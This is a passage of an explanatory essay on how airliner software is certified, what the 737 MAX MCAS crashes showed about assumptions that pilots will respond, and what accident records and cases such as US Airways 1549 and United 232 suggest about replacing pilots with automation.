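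Three industry standards describe the work. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, ARP4761A gives methods for analysing their safety, and DO-178C covers the software. According to *Making the Implicit Explicit*, by the NASA researcher Holloway, compliance with DO-178B, the previous edition, was the main route to software approval for about two decades. The standards are not law, and *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), guidance from the European regulator EASA, allows a developer to propose another method that makes the software equally safe.

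### From failure conditions to assurance levels

The process starts before anyone writes code. Engineers list the functions the aircraft and its systems must perform, such as showing the airspeed or slowing the aircraft on the runway. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped, or if it went wrong without anyone noticing. This functional hazard assessment produces a list of failure conditions, which the engineers grade by severity. According to LDRA, a supplier of software-testing tools, they then divide the functions among subsystems and assign each subsystem an assurance level that matches the harm its failure could cause.

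The effects and rates below come from the FAA's guidance. The five software levels come from DO-178C, and Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* matches them to the severity grades.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed rate per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A | Every condition within every decision |
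| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | $10^{-7}$ | B | Every decision, both ways |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or extra work for the crew | $10^{-5}$ | C | Every statement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or extra work | $10^{-3}$ | D | No set amount of code |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | Nothing |

A catastrophic failure condition must also never result from a single failure, however unlikely that failure is.

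Engineers can calculate failure rates for hardware from records of how often pumps, sensors and circuits break. A programming mistake, however, is present from the first flight and has its effect whenever particular inputs occur. The FAA's definitions therefore separate errors from failures, and software receives an assurance level instead of a failure rate. At the highest level, the developer has to meet 71 objectives, 43 of them about verification, according to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*. Each lower level has fewer objectives, and Level E has none.

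### Requirements, code and tests

Engineers first write requirements for what the software must do, then refine them until they are detailed enough to program from. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to the requirements. This reveals requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. The tests also cover invalid inputs, degraded sensor data and equipment failures, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes.

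Testers write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. For example, a rule might push an aircraft's nose down when three conditions all hold: the flaps are up, the autopilot is off, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) is above a limit. At Level C, one test with all three conditions true is enough, because it runs the nose-down command. Level B adds a test in which the rule does not fire. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes one test with all three true and three more with each condition false in turn. Testing every combination would take eight tests instead of four. For a rule with 20 conditions, it would take more than a million, while Level A would need 21.

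If the tests miss some code, the engineers must find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose. But structural coverage cannot reveal missing code. All four tests of the nose-down rule can pass even if nobody has considered a broken angle-of-attack sensor.

Formal proof can replace some of this testing. A proof shows mathematically that code meets a precisely stated requirement for every possible input, whereas a test tries only some inputs. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-333, a supplement on formal methods that developers must use together with DO-178C. Proof is best suited to replacing tests of individual pieces of code against their detailed requirements. Developers must then show in another way what structural coverage would have shown, such as the absence of unintended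 code. They also still test the finished program on the real computer, because a proof about the source code assumes that the compiler and processor behave as expected.

### What approval establishes

Approval gives good grounds for believing that the code meets its requirements. Engineers must also check that the requirements are correct and complete, but completeness is much harder to check because a missing requirement leaves nothing to trace. Reviews, simulations and experience with earlier aircraft reveal omissions but don't show that none remain.

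Approval doesn't establish a failure rate either. Level A software is paired with failure conditions that may occur at most once in a billion hours, but the pairing is a convention, and nobody has shown that Level A programs fail that rarely. The reasoning behind the standard is also partly unstated, so Holloway had to ask in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* which assumptions the guidance relies on and what claims it contains about test coverage.

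Supporters of the method point out that airliners have carried certified software for decades and that fatal accidents are very rare. The committee that revised DO-178B saw no need to make compliance harder. The large jets in Boeing's count of fatal accidents for 2016 to 2025, which includes other manufacturers' aircraft, flew about 650 million hours, more than any test programme could. If supporters are right that none of those accidents came from code that departed from its requirements, the formula for failure-free testing gives a 95 percent upper bound of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour on the rate of fatal accidents from all such faults together.

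But the record covers whole aircraft, which also have duplicated hardware, cautious designers, and pilots who take over when the automation disengages. There is no comparison group of airliners developed without the process. The result also depends on what counts as a software failure, because a crash caused by a bad requirement is not counted as a failure of the code. The record is therefore good evidence that certified code rarely departs from its requirements, but much weaker evidence that those requirements would be adequate without a crew to handle situations they miss.

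### How the pilot enters the calculation

When a manufacturer assesses the effects of a failure, the FAA lets it count on the crew to respond. The manufacturer has to verify that the aircraft gives a warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or overload the crew. If these conditions hold, the analysis assumes that the crew will always take the correct action, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error.

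Suppose an autopilot computer fails once in 100,000 hours. When it fails, it switches itself off and sounds a warning, and the pilot flies by hand. The manufacturer grades the failure "major" because it adds to the crew's work. With that grade, a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour is acceptable, and the software needs to meet only Level C.

Without a pilot, nobody is flying the aircraft after the computer switches off, so the same failure is catastrophic. The allowed rate falls from one in 100,000 hours to one in a billion, the software needs Level A, and a single computer is no longer acceptable. Adding a second computer seems to solve the problem. If each fails at rate $\lambda$, the chance that both fail during a flight of $T$ hours is about $(\lambda T)^2$, which makes the average rate per hour

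$$\lambda^2 T = (10^{-5})^2 \times 5 = 5 \times 10^{-10}$$

for a five-hour flight. This is half the limit, but only if the two computers fail independently. If 1 percent of failures disable both at once, perhaps through overheating or loss of power, the joint rate is at least $10^{-7}$, a hundred times too high. To stay within the limit, no more than one failure in 20,000 could have a shared cause. Two copies of the same program share every mistake in it, which is why the software would need the strictest assurance.

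A mismatch between two computers also does not show which one is wrong. On an aircraft with a crew, both can disconnect and the pilot can take over. A pilotless aircraft needs a third computer to outvote the faulty one, or some other way to identify it.

The assessment of the crewed aircraft depends on a pilot recovery rate that no manufacturer has to demonstrate. By the same arithmetic, if pilots failed to recover from one autopilot failure in 1,000, these failures would cause accidents at a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. To stay within the limit, pilots could fail to recover from at most one in 10,000. Developers of pilotless aircraft can fairly complain that they would have to meet a numerical requirement that crewed aircraft never had to meet, although their opponents can reply that the same two pilots also handle failures the assessment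 does not list.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An assessment of this kind for the Boeing 737 MAX relied on pilots to respond correctly. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reviewed the assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which was based on preliminary accident reports while the investigations were still under way.

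The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing's remedy included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS followed the three-condition rule described above, and a high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

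Boeing graded unintended activation of MCAS "major". To check the grade, its engineers moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator the way MCAS would and observed how pilots responded. Boeing assumed that crews would readily recognise the problem, counter it with the normal controls, act at once to relieve the force on the control column, and follow any memorised procedure that applied. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser includes switching off its electric motor. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with the FAA's rules. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it repeated the assessment and kept the grade.

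The simulator tests left out the fault that would trigger MCAS. A bad angle-of-attack sensor also feeds false data to other systems, so a real crew would face several alarms at once. On Lion Air Flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered this input, but MCAS activated again more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few inputs, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

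A different crew had dealt with the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. The captain switched off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. In *The Skill Assumption*, van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues report that a third pilot, in the observer's seat, had told the crew to switch off the trim, and suggest that he had time to spot the main threat because he was not busy flying.

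After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual revision describing the fault and instructing pilots to leave the electric trim off. Four months later, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the trim seems to have been on again. MCAS acted once more, and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

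Trained pilots did not carry out the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser at once. Van Paassen and colleagues, using Rasmussen's terms, explain that the crews probably knew the rule but had never learned to recognise the cue for it. The checklist applied when uncommanded movement "occurs continuously", but MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts. Some uncommanded movement was also normal, because another system on the 737 trims the aircraft without a command from the pilot. Before the first crash, pilots had received no information about MCAS, and their training for the new model was a course on a tablet. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing had rejected an indicator light for MCAS.

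MCAS received a high reading and did what its designers intended, and nothing in the NTSB account suggests a coding mistake. The requirements lacked a check on the reading, so even perfect tracing and testing of the code would not have prevented either crash. A rule that disabled MCAS when the two sensors disagreed by more than a few degrees would have stopped it on both flights. Boeing's assumption about pilots led to the wrong grade, which helps explain how the omission survived. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic failure conditions, so the grade allowed a design that one sensor could defeat.

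The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop better ways of checking assumptions about pilots. In 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to emphasise documenting pilot response times. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, but still lets them count a correct response as a safeguard.

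Both sides of the dispute can use this case. Pilots' unions can point out that approved, rule-based automation crashed two sound aircraft, and that people saved a third flight by switching the automation off. But two of the three crews failed, and the one that succeeded had an extra person with time to think. Since the solution was an existing procedure, this supports having spare attention in the cockpit more than the need for general intelligence.

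Supporters of automation can argue that the design was dangerous because it relied on pilots. If Boeing could not have relied on a crew, it would have had to grade the failure catastrophic, and the rules would have forbidden a design that depended on one sensor. The missing requirement was also simple, but it is easy to write in hindsight, and a strict grade helps only with hazards that somebody has identified and understood. If the developer of a pilotless aircraft made an equally bad assumption about something else, there would be no pilot on board to switch the system off.

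### What a pilotless system would have to add

Some developers intend to get pilotless aircraft approved by this established route. Robert Rose, the head of Reliable Robotics, told the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), "We don't use AI on the airplane." Jon Hanlon of Zipline, which delivers goods by drone, thinks developers can meet most existing rules by assigning the pilot's duties to the aircraft's systems or to a remote pilot. Zipline's aircraft handle their own faults with predefined responses, but a person steps in when something outside the aircraft changes, such as the weather.

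Duties that a rule spells out are easier to specify than the decisions crews make that no document fully describes. For example, a checklist may tell a crew to land at the nearest suitable airport but leave them to judge what is suitable. To write a software requirement for that judgement, engineers would have to specify the runway length, wind limits and acceptable weather, decide how much extra flying time a longer runway is worth, and say how the answer changes if the cabin is filling with smoke. They would also have to give the software the information a pilot would use, which could mean adding a sensor to detect burning that a pilot would smell.

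Combinations of alerts make the list much longer. An aircraft with 100 different alerts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. A default such as landing as soon as possible would cover many of these, so engineers don't need a separate rule for each, but they do need an order of priority for when two responses conflict. According to the NTSB, the crews in the MAX crashes lacked help with prioritizing their responses. It recommended systems that tell pilots which action to take first, which software would have to determine on a pilotless aircraft.

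Many of these decisions could be fatal if wrong, so the software that makes them would usually need Level A. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) report in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that the draft guidance for learned components covers only major and minor failure conditions. This favours written rules over learned components for now.

The hazard assessment would also become harder. The FAA points out that a complex system can still fail in simple ways. For example, a system that warns of dangerous wind ahead can give a false alert or misleading information, or stop predicting, all of which engineers can assess in advance. But a program that chooses where to land fails by choosing badly, and how bad a choice is depends on the weather, the fuel, the damage and what is on the ground. To write requirements for such choices, engineers would first need to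 know which ones crews make on ordinary flights, including those no manual mentions.

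## What records of ordinary flights show about pilots

Some of these choices are on record because airlines sometimes have a trained observer watch the crew on ordinary flights. The observer notes what made each flight harder, what mistakes the pilots made, and how they handled both. This is called a line operations safety audit. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) used audits of 9,155 flights. The working group, whose members came from regulators, manufacturers, airlines, unions and universities, compared the audits with three other kinds of record.

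| Record | Sample | Who supplies it | Selected results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line audits | 9,155 flights worldwide | Trained observers | Bad weather on almost 60 percent of flights, an equipment malfunction on 20 percent |
| Voluntary incident reports | 734 American reports from 2001 to 2007 | Pilots and air traffic staff | Trouble with the flight management system was the main problem with pilot inputs |
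| Major incidents | 20 worldwide | Official investigators | A malfunction in over 50 percent |
| Accidents | 26 worldwide | Official investigators | A malfunction in 15 percent, a manual handling error in over 60 percent |

Only one in ten audited flights followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the flight management system, the computer that holds the route. The working group concluded that pilots reduce risk "on a frequent basis" and that the aviation system relies on this. For example, regulators may accept less precise equipment if they can assume a pilot will check it. Some of the holding patterns stored in navigation databases are wrong, and the crew is responsible for noticing the errors.

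### From interventions to accidents prevented

These percentages don't measure how often pilots prevent accidents. Route changes are usually routine, the weather figure combines turbulence and thunderstorms without grading their severity, and most malfunctions don't lead to an incident.

The audits provide little evidence of how many accidents pilots prevent, because observers can record what a crew did but not what would have happened otherwise. If 20 percent of the 38.7 million flights that IATA counted in 2025 had a malfunction, that is about 7.7 million flights. If one in 100,000 of those would have ended in a fatal accident without a pilot's intervention, crews prevented 77 fatal accidents, about ten times as many as occurred. If the true share is one in 1,000, they prevented about 7,700. The audits give no reason to prefer either estimate.

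The number also depends on what replaces the pilots. If nothing had replaced them, nearly every flight would have crashed, but a machine that could run checklists and land would have failed only on problems it couldn't handle.

Observers also saw crews take risks by continuing unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft is close to the runway but too fast, too high or not properly set up for landing. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon such an approach and go around. In the audits, crews did so only 3 percent of the time. They landed within all limits 87 percent of the time, and in the remaining 10 percent they landed safely but exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly long. Software would follow the rule every time, but it is not obvious how much safer that would be, because 98 percent of the go-arounds also exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flap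 setting. A machine might fly go-arounds more accurately than these crews did.

NASA researchers have studied how often flights deviate from published procedures, and why. In 2018, Stewart and colleagues found that only 12 percent of flights fully followed the published path of their arrival route, according to *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023). In 2020, Holbrook and colleagues examined cases reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and found that more than 40 percent of the deviations were intentional. Pilots estimated that such adjustments were necessary on about half of all arrivals along published routes at Charlotte, North Carolina.

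The reasons for the changes included traffic, runway changes, trouble with the automation, and flawed procedures. Many of the changes came from air traffic control. A machine that could receive the controller's instructions could follow them, so most of these adjustments may require no improvisation. A flawed procedure is harder to handle because somebody has to notice that the published path will not work.

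The number of reports in the reporting system can't show how often something happens, because a crew that corrects a problem and thinks nothing of it will probably not report it. NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter describes the system as voluntary and confidential, and anyone may file a report. The system received over 100,000 reports in 2023, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. If NASA is right that the increase reflects a healthy safety culture, the number of reports depends partly on how willing people are to write them.

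### The 2023 study

Sarter and her colleagues at the University of Michigan wrote their study for the FAA, which published it with a notice that it is not agency policy. The study covers only airliners. They reviewed 92 publications and analysed 14 accidents, taken mainly from an FAA database of lessons learned and from ALPA's airmanship awards. They chose accidents that ended better than might have been expected, and classified the pilots' contributions using Rasmussen's levels of skill, rule and knowledge.

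Sarter and colleagues concluded that pilots cope with much variation every day, recognise when a checklist doesn't quite fit, and work out solutions by trial and error when there is no checklist. They expect that aircraft will continue to need human pilots for hidden hardware or software faults, unanticipated failures, and emergencies that set off too many alarms at once. They found that the second pilot shares the workload, helps in emergencies, and watches the instruments and surroundings. They think fast-moving or abnormal situations require "two pilots who complement and offload one another".

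The accidents are good evidence that crews can improvise, but they cannot show how often crews succeed, because the researchers selected them for their good outcomes. The study also did not collect records of ordinary flights. The gaps it lists in current knowledge include data on how crews adapt in daily operations and data on flying with fewer pilots.

Their forecast that people will continue to do the improvising relies on assessments from 2021 and earlier, which found that AI lacked common sense and could not reason about cause and effect. Like Cummings's judgements, the forecast needs checking against current models.

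The study and the 2013 report agree on most points, but they are not independent. Sarter belonged to the working group, and Kathy Abbott of the FAA, one of the group's three chairs, was later one of the study's two FAA sponsors. Another chair came from ALPA, which opposes smaller crews.

### What "pilot error" counts

Sarter and colleagues acknowledge that analysts and the media blame most aviation mishaps on pilot error. The closest figure in the working group's data is for manual handling errors, which occurred in over 60 percent of its 26 accidents, or at least 16. But the group chose accidents that involved control of the flight path, where handling errors are likely to be common, so this is not the share for all accidents. In over half of the 26, investigators also found that pilots had lost track of what the aircraft was doing, and in 27 percent they found that pilots had selected the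 wrong autopilot mode. These categories overlap because one accident can have several factors, and the share attributed to "pilot error" depends on which categories are included.

It also depends on how investigators look for causes. They traditionally work backwards from the crash, and Sarter and colleagues note that pilots are often the last people who could have prevented it. The chain of events therefore almost always includes something the crew did or failed to do. In the 737 MAX accidents, an investigator could stop at the crews' failure to keep the electric trim off, or go back further to a design that relied on one sensor. The working group found that investigation agencies differ in what they emphasise, and that current methods are poorly suited to diagnosing underlying factors such as company culture.

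Some accidents are never assigned a cause. Stevens reports in *AOPA’s Air Safety Institute Releases 35th Richard G. McSpadden Report* that the latest annual count for private flying in the United States listed 91 aeroplane accidents as "other and unknown". Leaving these out of the total would raise the percentage attributed to pilots without any change in how pilots flew.

A more serious problem is that the label covers both accidents in which the crew crashed a sound aircraft and accidents in which the crew failed to save a faulty one. Removing the pilots prevents the first kind, but it prevents the second only if the machine handles the faults better than the crews did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 accidents carry the label, and that in 30 of those the aircraft had already failed in some way. Removing the pilots would prevent 40 accidents, and preventing the other 30 would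 depend on how well the machine handled the failures. The label also leaves out successful rescues, which never become accidents.

The claim that pilots save flights every day is also hard to use as evidence. In ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), a NASA research team writes that airline pilots spend most of their time taking actions that improve safety. This may well be true, but an action can improve safety slightly without preventing an accident. BALPA, the British pilots' union, plans to ask its members for stories of how they worked as a team to handle technical faults and bad weather. Such stories would help engineers learn what crews do, but nobody could use them to calculate how often crews prevent accidents.

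The overall safety record doesn't show whether airliners need two pilots. In the foreword to ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), Ambrosi attributes more than 15 years of safe flying in the United States partly to having at least two rested pilots on the flight deck. But airliners also had at least two pilots in the 1990s, when the record was worse. According to the working group, the American fatality rate fell by 83 percent by 2007 under an industry safety programme that began in 1998. Because the number of pilots stayed the same, it can't explain that improvement. A second pilot could still be necessary to keep the rate low, but only flights with fewer pilots would show whether that is true.

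### Which interventions need a person

We would need to divide the interventions in these records into three kinds to decide what a machine must be able to do: those that a written rule could have covered, those that needed perception or conversation, and those that needed improvisation. The published percentages are not broken down this way. Sarter and colleagues come closest with Rasmussen's levels, but they applied them to accidents, and the levels describe how a person thinks, not what software could do. The records do contain examples of all three kinds.

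Rules could cover many of the routine precautions that pilots take. A pilot flying to Miami in August told researchers that he checks the fuel more carefully because thunderstorms may close the airport for a while. Software could add fuel according to the forecast and the season. It could also compare a stored holding pattern with the current chart, if somebody supplies the chart in a form it can read.

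Other interventions depend on hearing something and understanding what it means. One pilot listens in on the flight attendants' calls and learned from one that a passenger was ill before anyone told the cockpit. Crews also overhear controllers talking to aircraft ahead and start planning for a diversion. Another pilot wanted to divert to Dulles airport, but his colleagues pointed out that a thunderstorm was approaching it, and they agreed on Baltimore. The decision may be simple once a machine has the information, but getting the information requires speech recognition, better data links and some understanding of ordinary language. This would be difficult to achieve with rule-based automation, but it doesn't require general intelligence.

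Pilots improvise when checklists are not enough. The working group found cases in which the crew had no procedure because designers had not anticipated the failure, and others in which several failures required several checklists at once. It describes such cases as rare, but people it interviewed worried that they were becoming more common, because modern aircraft systems are so interconnected that manufacturers cannot test every combination of failures.

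Some cases could go in more than one group. Construction vehicles near a runway can disturb the radio beam that guides aircraft down to it. One experienced pilot who knew this said that in such a case "you just land the airplane". An engineer could write a rule against relying on the beam when there is construction nearby, but only after hearing about the problem from someone like him. Researchers could sort the audit narratives into these groups, but they would have to sort them again as the software improved.

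### Work that automation creates

Automation causes some of the problems that pilots solve. Dave McKenney, an airline captain and another of the working group's chairs, said in *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) that automated systems can increase workload and lead to errors, and that the industry relies on pilots when the systems fail. In a Boeing survey that the working group cites, 61 percent of pilots reported repeated difficulty with the flight management system in their first six months on a new type of aircraft, and only 25 percent said they had been adequately prepared.

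The group also had over 2,200 written accounts from audits in which observers rated the crew's use of automation as poor or outstanding. Trouble with autopilot modes contributed to more than 40 percent of the poor ratings during climb and descent. Calling out and checking each mode, as the procedures required, did not fully protect crews from confusion. The pilots who avoided it had thought ahead about what the aircraft would do in the selected mode.

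Removing the pilot would eliminate this kind of confusion about the autopilot, but it would not fix defects in the automation itself. One airline told the working group about a flight management system that accepted an instruction to reach a certain height by a certain point but gave wrong guidance for it. The result looked right at a glance. A crew that notices the error can fly the descent another way, but a pilotless aircraft would follow the guidance unless something else checked it.

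In the accidents, handling errors often occurred together with difficulty flying by hand after the automation had been in control. Pilots get little practice at this if their airline wants the autopilot on for most of the flight, and they then have to take over in a difficult situation. A machine that never hands over control avoids that problem, but it has to cope with whatever made the autopilot disconnect. Accidents of this kind are therefore weak evidence against pilots or for automation.

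### Single-pilot Citation jets

In principle, the best evidence about crew size would come from comparing the same aircraft flown by one pilot and by two. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might have made this possible in 1984, when it began to grant exemptions letting a single pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two. The FAA said at the time that no data specifically showed this would be less safe, and that the exemption would provide data to help it decide whether to change the general rule. In September 2026, it announced the end of these exemptions in its *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026).

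One reason was that training providers had broken the conditions. A review that began in 2024 found incomplete records, training in devices the exemptions did not allow, and improper checks of pilots' ability, some with falsified paperwork. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, 13 of the 14 exemption holders in one category lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended.

The other reason was the accident record. Over 18 years, two-pilot Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of Citation models approved for one pilot and also flown by one. Because both groups had only one pilot, the comparison does not measure the effect of removing the second. The difference may come from cockpits designed for two people, poor training, the age of the aircraft, or the kinds of flights they made.

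AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* also notes that the rate is per aircraft, not per flight hour. If the older jets each flew half as many hours as the other group, their accident rate per hour would be four times as high, and if they flew twice as many, the two rates would be equal. The FAA also had to make assumptions about how many pilots were on board, and it considered those assumptions conservative. Its notice mentions two fatal crashes in 2025, but investigators have not yet determined the cause of either.

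AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions* reports that two industry groups, the NBAA and Citation Jet Pilots, have asked for a 90-day pause and complained that the FAA has not released the accident data for others to analyse. The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, has since said he is open to restoring single-pilot flights with extra training or changes to the aircraft, but AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reports that he would still require an equivalent level of safety.

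The FAA could better estimate the value of a second pilot by comparing accidents per flight hour in these models when flown by one pilot and by two on similar trips. The aircraft are certified for two pilots and some owners fly them that way, so the accident records should already exist, though the flight hours may be harder to find.

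## Accidents and rescues

Investigation reports, unlike accident rates, can often show what a machine would have had to do to save a particular flight, because flight recorders preserve instrument readings and what the crew said and did. In three of the seven flights below, the crew coped with a badly damaged aircraft, and in a fourth with faulty automation. Pilots played a large part in two of the crashes, and investigators have not yet explained the most recent one.

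| Flight | Aircraft | What went wrong first | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United 232, 1989 | DC-10 | An engine burst and cut all the hydraulics | 112 of 296 on board |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Airbus A330 | A sensor unit sent false data | None of 315 |
| US Airways 1549, 2009 | Airbus A320 | Geese wrecked both engines | None of 155 |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Airbus A330 | Ice blocked the airspeed probes | All 228 |
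| Qantas 32, 2010 | Airbus A380 | An engine burst and damaged many systems | None of 469 |
| Germanwings 9525, 2015 | Airbus A320 | The co-pilot set a descent into the ground | All 150 |
| Air India 171, 2025 | Boeing 787 | Both engines lost their fuel supply, for reasons not yet known | 241 of 242, and 19 on the ground |

### Both engines out over New York

US Airways 1549 flew into a flock of Canada geese shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport and ditched in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), each engine ingested at least two birds of about eight pounds, one of which entered the core. The test that regulators require for the core uses a single 2.5-pound bird.

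The crew could not tell how badly the engines were damaged. The left engine was still turning and at one point seemed to recover, so the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, which were too damaged to restart. Airbus had designed his checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, where airliners spend most of their time, and the crew completed only about a third of it. Captain Chesley Sullenberger had already started the auxiliary power unit, an extra source of electricity, although this was the eleventh step on the list. The NTSB considered his decision critical because it kept the flight computers' stall protection working.

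The harder decision was where to land. The controller offered several runways, but Sullenberger later said that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", with nowhere else to go if the aircraft fell short. About a minute after the bird strike, he warned the controller that they might end up in the river. Airbus had foreseen a water landing without engines, since the checklist told the crew to choose a place for a forced landing or ditching, but it had not considered writing a checklist for a double engine failure at low altitude.

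Investigators later used an Airbus simulator to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. The simulator pilots knew what was coming and turned towards an airport as soon as the engines failed. They landed successfully in eight of 15 usable runs: two of six attempts at LaGuardia's runway 22, five of seven at its runway 13, and one of two at Teterboro in New Jersey. In one run, the pilot waited 35 seconds to allow for the time a real crew needs to recognise the problem and decide what to do, and the attempt failed.

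The tests suggest that a crew could have returned safely if it had reacted at once. They don't support the broader conclusion in MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) that Sullenberger could have returned safely. Airbus called a return "technically feasible" but still thought the pilots had made the right decision.

During the 35-second delay, an aircraft gliding at 220 knots covers about two nautical miles. If it is flying away from the runway, it ends up two miles further away and has also lost the height it needed to glide two miles. A program that reacted in a second or two would avoid most of that loss.

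Researchers have since written such a program. *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies* (2017) applies its planner to Flight 1549.

The program calculates and ranks gliding paths to nearby runways, and the researchers ran it for starting points from 4 to 24 seconds into the emergency. They assumed that the aircraft would glide 17.25 feet forward for each foot of height lost, and repeated some runs with a ratio of 19. The airline's checklist gave a range of 2.5 miles per 1,000 feet, or about 15 to 1 if those miles are nautical. From 3,000 feet, an aircraft would glide about one nautical mile farther at 17.25 to 1 than at 15 to 1, which could decide whether it reaches the runway.

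A planner of this kind doesn't need general intelligence or information about why the engines stopped, but it must be able to detect that thrust will not return. The NTSB found that no engine on the market could identify what kind of damage it had suffered, and that the military and NASA had abandoned three projects to develop this technology because of a lack of money. Engineers would also have to decide in advance how to weigh a runway beyond Manhattan that the aircraft might not reach against a river that it certainly would.

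Software would probably have flown the glide more accurately. The flight recorder shows that the Airbus's flight controls only protected against a stall, although Cummings credits them with handling the glide speed. Sullenberger flew more slowly than he intended for most of the descent and was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest recommended speed in the last 200 feet. The low speed contributed to a hard impact that damaged the fuselage. The aircraft's low-speed warning did not sound because ground-proximity alerts took priority over it.

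The NTSB attributed the good outcome mostly to "a series of fortuitous circumstances", including calm water, good visibility, an experienced crew and nearby boats. Many of the passengers might have died if the crew had made the same decisions on a foggy night.

### Flying on engine thrust alone

United 232 was cruising over Iowa when the fan disc in its tail engine broke apart. The fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The designers had thought the loss of all three so unlikely that the crew had no procedure for it.

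Captain Al Haynes and his crew found they could still steer a little by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, came forward to work the throttles. They reached the airport at Sioux City about 45 minutes after the failure. The aircraft touched down much too fast, with one wing low, and broke up, but 184 people survived. American investigators later had other DC-10 pilots attempt the landing in a simulator. The investigators concluded that touching down at a chosen point was largely a matter of luck, and that airlines could not usefully train crews to do it.

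Pilots can steer an aircraft without working flight controls by changing engine thrust. More thrust makes the aircraft climb, and less makes it descend. More thrust on the left engine swings the nose to the right, and the sideways airflow then banks the aircraft into a right turn. But engines respond slowly, and the aircraft tends to rise and fall in long waves while its nose swings from side to side, so a pilot who reacts to its current motion will often make the next wave worse. Pilots using the throttles by hand can hold the flight path to within only about 2 to 4 degrees. A normal approach descends at about 3 degrees, so the error can be as large as the whole descent angle.

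NASA wrote a program to control an aircraft with engine thrust alone. The pilot selects a flight path and direction with the ordinary autopilot controls, and the computer measures how the aircraft is moving and adjusts the thrust to damp its oscillations. According to Kolano, NASA's test pilot Gordon Fullerton thought an F-15 fighter was unlikely to land safely with manual throttles, but the aircraft landed safely with the program in April 1993. On 29 August 1995, Fullerton landed an MD-11, the successor to the DC-10, in what NASA calls the first landing of a transport aircraft under engine power only. *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* reports that the MD-11 needed only software changes to its existing computers.

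In this case, a narrow algorithm did better than the improvisation that inspired it, although NASA tested it on an undamaged aircraft. The pilot also still had to decide to use the system and choose where to go. A pilotless aircraft would need other software to make those decisions, including a way to detect that its controls had stopped working.

Pilots can occasionally land an airliner using only the throttles, without help from software. In 2003, a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 leaving Baghdad and destroyed its hydraulics, and the crew of three landed it this way. Defense Daily's *system enables safe landings with total failure of normal flight controls* reports a call for the government to develop, certify and fund NASA's system for airliners, as a cheaper alternative to missile defences. NASA's software had already been shown to work, but it had not entered service.

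### Dozens of failures at once

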